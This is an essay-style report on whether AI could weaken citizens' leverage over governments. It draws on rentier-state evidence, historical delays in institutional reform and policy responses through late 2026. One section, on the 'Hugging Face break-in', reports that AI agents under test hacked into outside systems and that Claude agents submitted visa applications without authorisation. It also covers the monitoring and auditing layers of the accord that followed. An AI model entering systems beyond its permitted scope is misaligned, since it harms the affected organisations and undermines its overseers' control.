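Irwin and colleagues name Oman and Saudi Arabia among the states where oil wealth has left most citizens in abject poverty, but a country with nine child deaths per 1,000 births does not fit that description. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference between oil states by the threats their rulers face. Gulf monarchs who feared revolt built welfare states, while Equatorial Guinea's president shared the oil money among a small circle.

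This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view that fear of unrest matters. It also shows that a government can provide services without sharing power, as Oman's rulers did, whereas the argument about AI tends to combine the two. Citizens of an AI-funded state might likewise keep their hospitals but lose their say in government.

Drago and Laine doubt that such a bargain would last, because a regime can always return to repression and AI would help it detect revolts early. Oman's services improved for about four decades, so these bargains can last a long time. But Oman's rulers still needed people to staff the army and the ministries. Oil removes a state's need for taxpayers, and AI might also remove its need for soldiers and officials. There is no historical case of a state that needed none of these groups.

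### Votes, courts and pensions

One objection accepts that AI could do most work but denies that democratic rulers would then have less reason to provide services. People can vote without earning a wage, so an elected leader who cuts services for people without jobs may lose office, however much the AI companies pay in tax. The more people lose their jobs, the more votes there are for helping them.

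Pensioners are good evidence that governments will support people whose work they don't rely on. Most pensioners do no paid work, and few governments expect to profit from their future productivity. Yet pensions and other cash benefits take up a large part of public budgets in the EU. Governments may pay partly because pensioners earned their claims while working, and partly because their working children would otherwise have to support them. Both reasons would weaken for a generation that had never found jobs, though pensioners' votes would matter just as much.

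*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is much more pessimistic about what voting can do. It argues that democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates, so oversight will do no better against AI companies. That claim is too strong, because governments in the EU spend much of their tax revenue on health care, schools and benefits that poorer people could not afford to buy. The weaker claim that money buys influence over laws is more plausible. Carvalho cites American research in which the wealthy had far more influence over policy than the middle class or the poor.

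Democracy has also been declining for reasons other than AI. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites counts by V-Dem, a project that rates political systems, of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first autocratic majority in twenty years. Nearly 40 percent of people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, and about 5 percent in countries that are becoming more democratic. Almost all of these governments still need their citizens' work, so that need does not reliably protect democracy. The figures also make Norway's example less reassuring, since few countries start with institutions as strong.

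Courts don't depend on wages either, and a judge can rule for someone who pays no tax. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can break the curse, and they think democracy is probably necessary for that. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laws depend on people to write, interpret and enforce them. If AI did this work and the laws became too complex for people to understand, a right might remain in law while few citizens could tell whether officials were respecting it. This prediction concerns badly designed automation, and a legislature could reduce the risk by keeping people in charge of particular decisions.

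Leaders also need the people who work for them. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, Myerson (2024) argues that a state needs agents who expect national leaders to reward their service. A leader who cheats these agents may lose them to a rival. This gives officials and officers some power even in a dictatorship, which they would lose if AI replaced them. Somebody would still have to control the AI, but rewarding a few dozen engineers and commanders would cost a leader far less than rewarding an army.

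### Citizens as owners

If AI moves income from labour to capital, citizens who own capital need not lose money or influence. They would still pay taxes, and companies would still want their savings. Autor and Kausik think a lower labour share can raise wages, but they warn of political dangers, possibly even to the stability of democratic governments, if workers do not own a significant part of the capital. They cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which plausibly benefits most Norwegians, as a counterexample.

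Much depends on who controls the ownership of AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state collects income from AI and hands it out, citizens come to rely on the state just as it stops relying on them. They say this redistribution solves an economic problem by shifting the burden onto politics. The state would then have economic leverage over its people. A government can threaten to stop someone's payments more easily than it can confiscate shares held in their own name, although payments and shares are both safe only while courts protect them.

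Holmes (2026) makes a related objection in The Korea Times. He argues that a society living on stipends could keep up its spending and still hollow out citizenship, because people would receive income they neither owned nor governed. He wants democratic control over the infrastructure that AI depends on. Evidence about incomes cannot settle his objection, because he is concerned about a loss of standing that would remain even if the payments were generous and permanent.

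### Whether citizens could win influence back

AI might also make citizens better at holding governments to account, which would weaken or reverse the loop. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their own past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* goes further and imagines giving everyone political intelligence that would make representatives more faithful and institutions more responsive, provided that people shape the technology well. Page also describes a bad scenario resembling the surveillance state in Orwell's *1984*.

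People benefit from better information only if they know what to ask. *The Division of Understanding*, an April 2026 paper, models how work affects people's ability to judge policy. In this model, efficient firms divide labour narrowly, so most workers learn what makes them productive but not what they would need to judge government well. The political effect of AI then depends on whether it takes over the specialists' narrow tasks or the work of the coordinators who fit those tasks together. Myerson's networkers include many of the coordinators. If they lose their work, fewer people may practise the broad thinking that politics requires, even though everyone has a better source of facts.

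The best evidence that citizens' influence could be hard to recover comes from China. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments there respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems. The purchases reduce later unrest and fund further innovation in surveillance, which creates a reinforcing loop. The same group found that China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. This research shows what AI can do for a government that already faces few checks, but not that AI would turn a democracy into such a government.

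Power could also become less concentrated. Chan and colleagues note that checks on power may survive if AI capabilities spread to many countries and companies, or if AI helps defenders more than attackers. AI may also surpass humans in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give societies more time to react.

Citizens may also find new things to withhold. Data centres need land, water, electricity and local permission, as Holmes points out, and communities in the US have already forced companies to cancel projects. This leverage is limited because a company that one county turns away can build in another, and the people who live near data centres are a small minority of those whose jobs or taxes AI might affect.

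Myerson's remedy also begins locally. He argued in *Outlook for democracy and democratic institutions* (2021) that autonomous, elected local governments are the essential elements of civil society, and in his note on AI he calls for strengthening the local foundations of political institutions. A mayor who owes her position to local voters does not need a national leader's favour to keep it. She also governs many caretakers, whose work is the hardest to do over the internet. Strong local governments would help against a slow loss of influence but would protect much less against the sudden seizure of power that worries Chan and colleagues.

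## How fast earlier economic changes altered institutions

Whether citizens keep their influence and governments keep their revenue depends partly on how quickly laws, taxes and welfare systems adapt. In past upheavals the delay has ranged from about a month to well over a century. These figures depend on when one thinks the economic change began and which law one counts as the response. A law can also take years to have an effect, because someone has to hire inspectors, collect money or pay benefits.

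### Engels' pause

The example economists cite most often is Britain's Industrial Revolution. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described a country whose factories were making their owners rich while workers' pay did not rise, and the economic historian Robert Allen later named the period after him. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for prices) grew by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years output per worker grew by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

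Allen explains the turn with a model of saving and investment. New machinery made capital scarce, so the return on it rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the mid-nineteenth. These profits made Britain more unequal, but owners saved part of them and bought more machines. Once owners had enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages rose with productivity and the pause ended. This worked because the machines still needed people to run them. In Restrepo's model, computers can do all essential work, so further investment would not raise wages in the same way.

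Later research suggests the pause was less severe. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's wage series but used newer data on output. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16 percent and real wages by about 12 percent. Wages fell further behind after 1820, but by 1850 the gap was small again. Crafts argues that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly, at a little under 0.4 percent a year.

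Estimates of wage growth vary widely. For 1780 to 1840, Crafts lists increases of 12 percent, 18 percent (Allen's own series), 35 percent and 46.5 percent, while output per worker grew by 38 percent. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) based the 35 percent estimate in *Unreal wages?* on records of workers hired by the year, so they did not have to guess how many days a labourer worked. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher figures, but the highest would mean there was no pause.

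Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen finds that it fell to 44 percent. Living standards can stagnate while labour's share holds up because workers did not mainly buy what they made. Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The weaver can buy no more bread than before, but the mill now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him. Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of technology sharply reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

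The argument continues, and Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840. An average also hides the people who lost most. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call the collapse of wages in weaving "incontrovertible", whatever happened to wages elsewhere. They quote three other economists who note that, by many estimates, workers' pay took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect productivity gains.

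### Factory laws, the vote and social insurance

Parliament first regulated cotton mills in 1802, when it limited the hours of pauper apprentices. In 1819 it barred children under nine from cotton mills. Neither law came with professional inspectors, and mill owners could mostly ignore them. Serious enforcement began only after Parliament appointed four inspectors for textile mills in 1833, 31 years after the first law. Further laws came faster, because campaigners could cite the inspectors' reports and seek amendments to the existing act. By 1847 they had won a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills.

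Britain extended the vote in steps between 1832 and 1928. About one adult man in five could vote in England and Wales after the Reform Act of 1832, and about one in three after the act of 1867. An act of 1884 raised the share to about three in five across the United Kingdom. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30 in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. The First World War hastened the 1918 act, partly because soldiers serving abroad no longer met the residence rules and Parliament had to rewrite them anyway. Historians disagree about what drove the earlier steps, and industrialisation was only one of the pressures.

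Social insurance came later still. Parliament voted for old-age pensions in August 1908, and the first pensioners collected their money only five months later, in January 1909, because the Post Office already had a counter in every town. Unemployment insurance took longer. Parliament approved it in 1911 for about 2.25 million workers in trades such as building and shipbuilding, and the first benefits followed in 1913. It relied on a network of state labour exchanges that had opened only in 1910. In 1920 Parliament extended the scheme to about 11 million workers.

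In 1769, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame and James Watt patented an improved steam engine. Britain got enforced factory law 64 years later, in 1833, and unemployment insurance 142 years later, in 1911. But Crafts finds that steam had little effect on productivity before 1830, and counting from then, the delays are 3 years and 81 years. Part of the delay in British reform was therefore due to the economy changing slowly.

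### The Depression and the wars

The United States had no national old-age pension when share prices crashed in October 1929. By 1933 about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. President Roosevelt set up a committee to design a system in June 1934, and he signed the Social Security Act on 14 August 1935, less than 14 months later.

Mass unemployment was one reason for that speed, but the committee could also draw on existing programmes. More than half the states already had pension laws, though many paid little, and European countries had run social insurance for decades. There was also organised pressure from the huge following of Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor who proposed paying 200 dollars a month to everyone over 60 who retired, provided they spent it within 30 days. His plan was meant to both support the elderly and revive spending, and it made the administration's plan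 look modest.

Social Security benefits took much longer to arrive than the law took to pass. Employers and workers began paying contributions in 1937, and the first monthly pensions went out in January 1940. For those three years the system collected more than it paid out, which did nothing to relieve the slump that had prompted it. The act also excluded farm labourers and domestic servants, and covered only about half of all jobs until Congress began to extend it in 1950.

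War changed taxation much faster. Before the Second World War, income tax fell mainly on fairly prosperous people. About 4 million Americans owed it in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. Congress lowered the threshold in 1942, and from July 1943, less than 19 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, employers deducted the tax from each pay packet. Britain began a similar system in 1944.

The groundwork for a mass income tax had taken far longer. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and a constitutional amendment allowed one only in 1913. Employers had been deducting Social Security contributions from wages since 1937. When the war made a mass tax politically possible, the legal power and the payroll offices already existed.

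Wartime taxes do not always last. The top rate of US income tax rose to 77 percent in 1918 and fell to 25 percent by 1925. After 1945 rates fell less and most workers kept paying income tax, because governments had taken on permanent costs such as large armies, veterans' benefits and pensions. In Britain, the economist William Beveridge published a plan in December 1942 for insurance covering the whole population, and most of it was in force by July 1948.

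### Trade with China

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* that this rise eliminated a net 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. The figure includes losses at suppliers and at local businesses whose customers had less to spend.

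An Economist editorial, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, points out that the 2 million jobs lost are no more than a typical month's layoffs in the US. The comparison is misleading, because most people laid off in a typical month find other work, while the 2 million is the loss that remained after new jobs offset part of it. But the editorial is right that a shock can be small next to the national labour market and still have large political effects. The losses fell on particular towns that made furniture, textiles or toys, and people there could see who their competitor was.

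For years the national response was weak. Most leaders of both parties favoured free trade, and the main federal programme for workers displaced by imports, which dated from 1962, was small. President Trump imposed the first broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, nearly 17 years after China joined the WTO. He could act quickly because the Trade Act of 1974 allowed a president to impose them without a vote in Congress.

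Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, found that the tariffs produced no gain in employment or earnings in the protected regions through 2023. According to the 2024 version of the paper, people in those regions still became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and to elect Republicans to Congress. An institutional response can therefore satisfy voters without repairing the damage that provoked it, which weakens the pressure for a response that would.

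A second and much larger round began in April 2025. In *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV* (2026), Krugman calculates that the rates first announced would have raised the average US tariff from about 2.5 percent to about 20 percent, close to its level after the tariff act of 1930. Importers actually paid lower rates. The Independent's *Trump’s tariffs are set to cost the average household an extra $1,300* (2026) reported an average of 9.9 percent in February, the highest since 1946. The Supreme Court then struck down many of the tariffs, and the administration replaced them first with a temporary surcharge and then, in July, with tariffs under another section of the 1974 act.

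By then the average tariff rate was 7.4 percent, according to Fitch Ratings' *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls to 7.4% on Latest Tariffs* (2026). One reason was a jump in imports of electronics and semiconductors, from 340 billion dollars in 2024 to an annual rate of about 800 billion. Most of these imports are exempt, so the AI hardware boom is probably helping to lower the average. A president could change tariffs within weeks under existing law, and a court could undo those changes almost as fast.

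### How voters responded to imports and robots

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured the political effect of Chinese imports by comparing US districts whose industries faced different amounts of new competition. To exclude changes caused by American demand, they used only the part of import growth that came from China's growing ability to export. They compared a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th:

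| Outcome | Effect of higher exposure | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points | 0 to +1.9 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | 0 to +23 |

The second effect is much larger than the first because Republicans gained in close districts, where a few votes decide a seat, while their overall share of the House vote barely changed. Until 2008 the exposed districts were no more likely to elect Republicans, although an earlier study found that their representatives already voted for more protection against imports. Moderates lost ground everywhere, as mostly white areas moved towards conservative Republicans and areas where white people were a minority moved towards liberal Democrats.

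Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". They calculate that if Chinese imports had risen half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency, but this assumes the imports affected the election only through local party vote shares. They also cite a study of earlier presidential elections that found exposure to Chinese imports hurt Republicans instead.

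Robots have had a similar effect in Europe. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They counted a region as more exposed to robots if more of its jobs were in industries that use many of them, such as car making. Because a booming region might buy robots and also vote differently, they predicted each country's robot purchases from those of other countries. One standard deviation more exposure raised the radical right's vote share, which averaged 5.7 percent, by 1.8 percentage points.

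They also estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that people of the same age, sex, education and region used to hold. This measure includes the exposure of a young man who delivers parcels but would once have worked at a car plant. In their follow-up paper, the gap in radical-right voting between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure was 3.5 points, according to Bocconi University, where all three work. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

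Left-wing parties, which usually promise more redistribution, did not gain. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer believed such promises from governments short of money, and that weaker trade unions had cut the link between workers and the left. Stanig, one of the team, told PsyPost that they suspected union decline was part of the reason and were collecting data to test this.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) finds that the result holds after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to trade. But the 2019 estimates compare regions within the same country and election, so they cannot measure how much of the radical right's national growth came from robots. None of these studies measures whether the votes led to new laws. They show that economic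 losses can change who governs within about a decade, but this comes before institutional change and does not guarantee it.

### Pandemic payments

In the spring of 2020, governments created income support for tens of millions of people within weeks. The US declared a national emergency on 13 March, Congress passed its main relief act two weeks later, and the first payments of up to $1,200 per adult reached bank accounts in mid-April. Britain announced on 20 March that it would pay 80 percent of furloughed workers' wages, up to £2,500 a month. Employers could start claiming a month later, and the scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs.

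The US and British governments relied on records they already had. The US tax authority had the bank details of millions of people who had received refunds, and people who did not file tax returns often waited longer for payments. British employers already reported pay to the tax office online every payday. American unemployment offices had much older systems, and many could not calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. Congress therefore added a flat 600 dollars a week to unemployment benefits, which left many low-paid workers with more than they had earned at work.

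Most of this support ended almost as quickly. The extra 600 dollars stopped after four months, at the end of July 2020, and Britain's wage scheme closed in September 2021. In the second half of 2021, American parents received monthly payments of up to 300 dollars per child, which stopped in December when the Senate did not pass an extension. Child poverty, measured with such benefits included, rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022 as this and other support ended.

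Legislators had written expiry dates into the programmes, so they would end unless legislators voted to keep them. Governments had also borrowed the money, so they could act without first deciding whose taxes to raise. A permanent scheme would have required that decision.

### Weeks, years and decades

The table gives the delay until each change took effect.

| Change | Clock starts | In effect | Delay | Afterwards |
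|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic payments | Emergency declared, March 2020 | April 2020 | 4 weeks | Ended |
| US income tax on most workers' pay | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | July 1943 | 19 months | Still in force |
| US federal pensions | Crash of October 1929 | January 1940 | 10 years | Expanded |
| US tariffs on Chinese goods | China joins the WTO, December 2001 | July 2018 | 17 years | Raised further |
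| British factory inspection | Patents of 1769 | 1833 | 64 years | Expanded |
| Vote for nearly all British men | Patents of 1769 | 1918 | 149 years | Still in force |

The historical record makes it plausible that AI will lead states to change emergency payments within years, but it is weak evidence for equally fast changes to almost any other institution. If AI caused mass layoffs next year, a rich country could probably raise unemployment benefits within weeks. Moving most of the tax burden from wages to consumption or capital would be closer to the wartime case, which required a national emergency, a constitutional power that had taken 18 years to win, and an existing system of payroll deductions. Lasting rights have mostly taken decades to establish, even where campaigners were well organised.

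These cases probably make institutions look more responsive than they are, because each one ended in a reform. Allen describes a second long period, beginning in the 1970s, in which the average real wage in Britain and the US was flat and inequality grew. Over the next half-century, neither country made a change as large as the introduction of social insurance.

### Where AI may differ

Institutions could respond faster to AI than these cases suggest because it could hurt office workers, whereas Chinese imports and robots mostly hurt factory workers. The Economist's editorial argues that office workers have more political and social influence, so even a small number of layoffs could provoke a backlash. Education does not seem to prevent a political reaction. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, a 2025 study, found that graduates who feel threatened by technology also change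 which parties they prefer.

Governments might also find it easier to fund redistribution. Colantone, one of the three researchers on robots and voting, notes that import competition destroyed whole industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and produce income that a government could redistribute. But a government can do this only if it can tax those firms, and much of the income from AI may go to companies abroad.

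Other differences suggest that the response to AI would be slower. The pandemic hit nearly everyone within the same few weeks, nobody blamed the people who lost their jobs, and most people expected it to pass. AI would more likely affect one occupation after another, with some people gaining while others lost, and its effects would have no clear end date for Congress to write into a bill. In US payroll data, the effect so far has been that firms hired fewer young people, and those not hired are harder to count and organise than the staff of a closed factory.

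If AI made states and employers less dependent on people before new rights became law, citizens pressing for reform would have less bargaining power than British workers had in 1867 or 1918.

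## What governments have changed so far

People who say that AI has already reorganised government may mean any of three changes. Legislators have written rules for the companies that develop AI. They have also written a few rules about AI's effects on jobs and public money. And officials have begun to use AI themselves, for instance to check benefit claims. Only the rules about jobs and public money would directly affect wages and tax revenue, and governments have done the least in that area. A country with strict rules for AI companies can still fund its pensions from the same wage taxes as before.

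### Rules for companies that develop AI

The European Union has the most extensive law, the AI Act. It covers developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and companies that use AI for purposes the law classes as high-risk, including hiring and decisions on benefits. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

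Companies were due to comply with the high-risk duties from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The parts of the law that matter most to job applicants and benefit claimants are therefore at least a year away.

In the US, the binding laws come from the states. California and New York both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. For each law, the table counts from the date legislators or the Commission first proposed it, which is earlier than the signing date that news reports usually give.

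| Law | Proposed | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 63 months to enforcement |
| EU high-risk duties | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| California's developer law | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

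Colorado weakened its 2024 law against discrimination by AI before it took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing to block the original. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

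### The Hugging Face break-in

Governments reacted quickly after AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta has also reported an incident.

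The US government's main response was a voluntary agreement, signed 80 days after the break-in began. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*.

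Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also promise to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which suggests that the summer's incidents shaped the text. The companies took on no new legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

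Officials and companies set the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but finds the government's role undefined. Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues companies for misleading the public, might be able to enforce the companies' public promises. That would give the accord some legal force without a vote in Congress, but nobody has tried it.

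Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported his appointment on 4 October. The force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It is considering whether developers should have to report incidents. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The force's charter, described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, also requires it to study the possible harm from too much regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress has not authorised the force.

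The preference for voluntary measures predates the break-in. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test early versions of their models, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported. In June, Trump ordered officials to design a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. They finished on time, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the result. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi, the US also announced an AI-incident channel and regular talks with China. These measures put no duties on developers in either country.

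The European Commission could go further because its powers took effect three weeks after the break-in. On 11 September a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that it plans formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

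The Commission's case may fail. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The Act also exempts research, though Bloomberg's sources think the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their research.

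| Response | Months after the break-in | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU statement on recalling models | 2 | The power exists, but the Commission has not used it |
| White House accord | 2.5 | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | 3 | None, recommendations due in February |
| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 | Companies can face fines for misleading answers |
| EU formal proceedings | 5 to 6, if they go ahead | Could lead to fines or restrictions |

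The Commission's first formal requests for information, sent in late August, were more routine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, but the largest group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

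### Jobs, taxes and benefits

Governments have passed almost no laws on the economic effects of AI. As of early December 2026, no national legislature appears to have passed a broad tax or benefit reform because of it. There are many proposals, including public wealth funds and taxes on AI tokens, but the wage taxes and benefit systems that would come under strain are essentially the same as before ChatGPT.

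The exceptions mostly concern how employers make decisions. Under a law signed in August 2024, Illinois employers have been barred since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and must tell workers when they use it for these decisions. California, whose governor vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, has gone further by banning firing decisions made by AI alone. But such a ban regulates who makes the decision, so a company could still replace its whole call centre with AI if a manager approved the dismissals.

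Chinese labour law gives workers some protection against being replaced by AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a man who collected map data by hand after it automated his work. Chinese employers may end a contract if there is a major change in circumstances that neither side could have foreseen. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own choice and did not count as such a change.

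A Chinese employer usually has to pay a worker two months' pay for each year of service after an unlawful dismissal, compared with one month's pay after a lawful one, so unlawfully dismissing someone with ten years' service costs an extra ten months' pay. The extra payment works a little like the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, except that the employer pays it once and the money goes to the worker. It protects only people who already have a job, while the US payroll data suggest that AI first affects people whom firms never hire.

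Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres, which has slowed their construction. This could weaken the loop in which AI income pays for more AI, but it doesn't change the tax system or help people who lose their jobs.

### AI in government offices

Albania's "AI minister" is the best-known case of a government using AI in its own work. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the title to Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's services website, and said it would take over decisions on public tenders to prevent bribery. Rama kept legal responsibility for it. There is little public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. In December 2025, the head of the state agency that built Diella was placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Even if software scores every bid, the people who write the criteria and run the software can still be bribed.

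The results governments have measured are mixed. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant for three months and reported saving 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial over the same period and found no clear evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering a billion dollars of cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year, although older methods might have caught some of it.

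Benefits are harder to automate, because mistakes hurt people with little money. Amsterdam spent years building a model to pick out welfare applications that needed checking, and made unusual efforts to remove bias. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model flagged more people than caseworkers did, was no better at finding the applications that needed checking, and showed new biases, so the city dropped it. Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, to estimate whether people on benefits had been overpaid. The government unlawfully demanded about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the scheme and refunded them.

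In 2025, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI program to choose Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the program read only the first few pages of each contract and valued more than 1,000 of them at 34 million dollars each, though some were worth as little as 35,000 dollars. The same year, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers noticed errors that came from staff using AI to draft them.

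Since January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, has had private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in six states. A clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial interest in refusals. Patients can appeal to the state.

So far these systems assist officials and have not removed the state's need for them. The US government shed roughly 300,000 employees in 2025, but mostly through buyouts and a hiring freeze, and it had not first shown that AI could do their work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state could run without cooperative officials. That has not happened yet, but errors like those in the Veterans Affairs program suggest that a government may cut staff before the software is ready.

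### What voters asked for in November 2026

The US midterm elections of 3 November gave the clearest evidence of what voters want governments to do about AI, though much of it concerned data centres. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count of 44 local measures restricting data centres that voters approved. Other counts differ slightly because some results came in late. The industry won in one place, Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand residents. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

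The measures ranged from public approval requirements to outright bans. Voters in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Several Ohio cities banned data centres above 25 megawatts. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and its local governments had already imposed 125 temporary bans, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) argues that the concentration of measures in Ohio and their variety make the national picture less uniform than opponents of data centres claim.

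The votes will affect construction less in the short term than the margins suggest. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent voted for restrictions, but WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) predicts that projects that already have permits will go ahead largely as planned. Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction. Campaigners are collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would ban large data centres, which would have a far greater effect than any city's vote.

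Polls show wide opposition to data centres, but the level varies with the question and who is asked. The New Republic cites an August survey by Heatmap in which 75 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. In an October poll of Ohio adults reported by FOX 2 Detroit, the figure was 55 percent. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites another Ohio poll in which 71 percent wanted a temporary ban on new construction.

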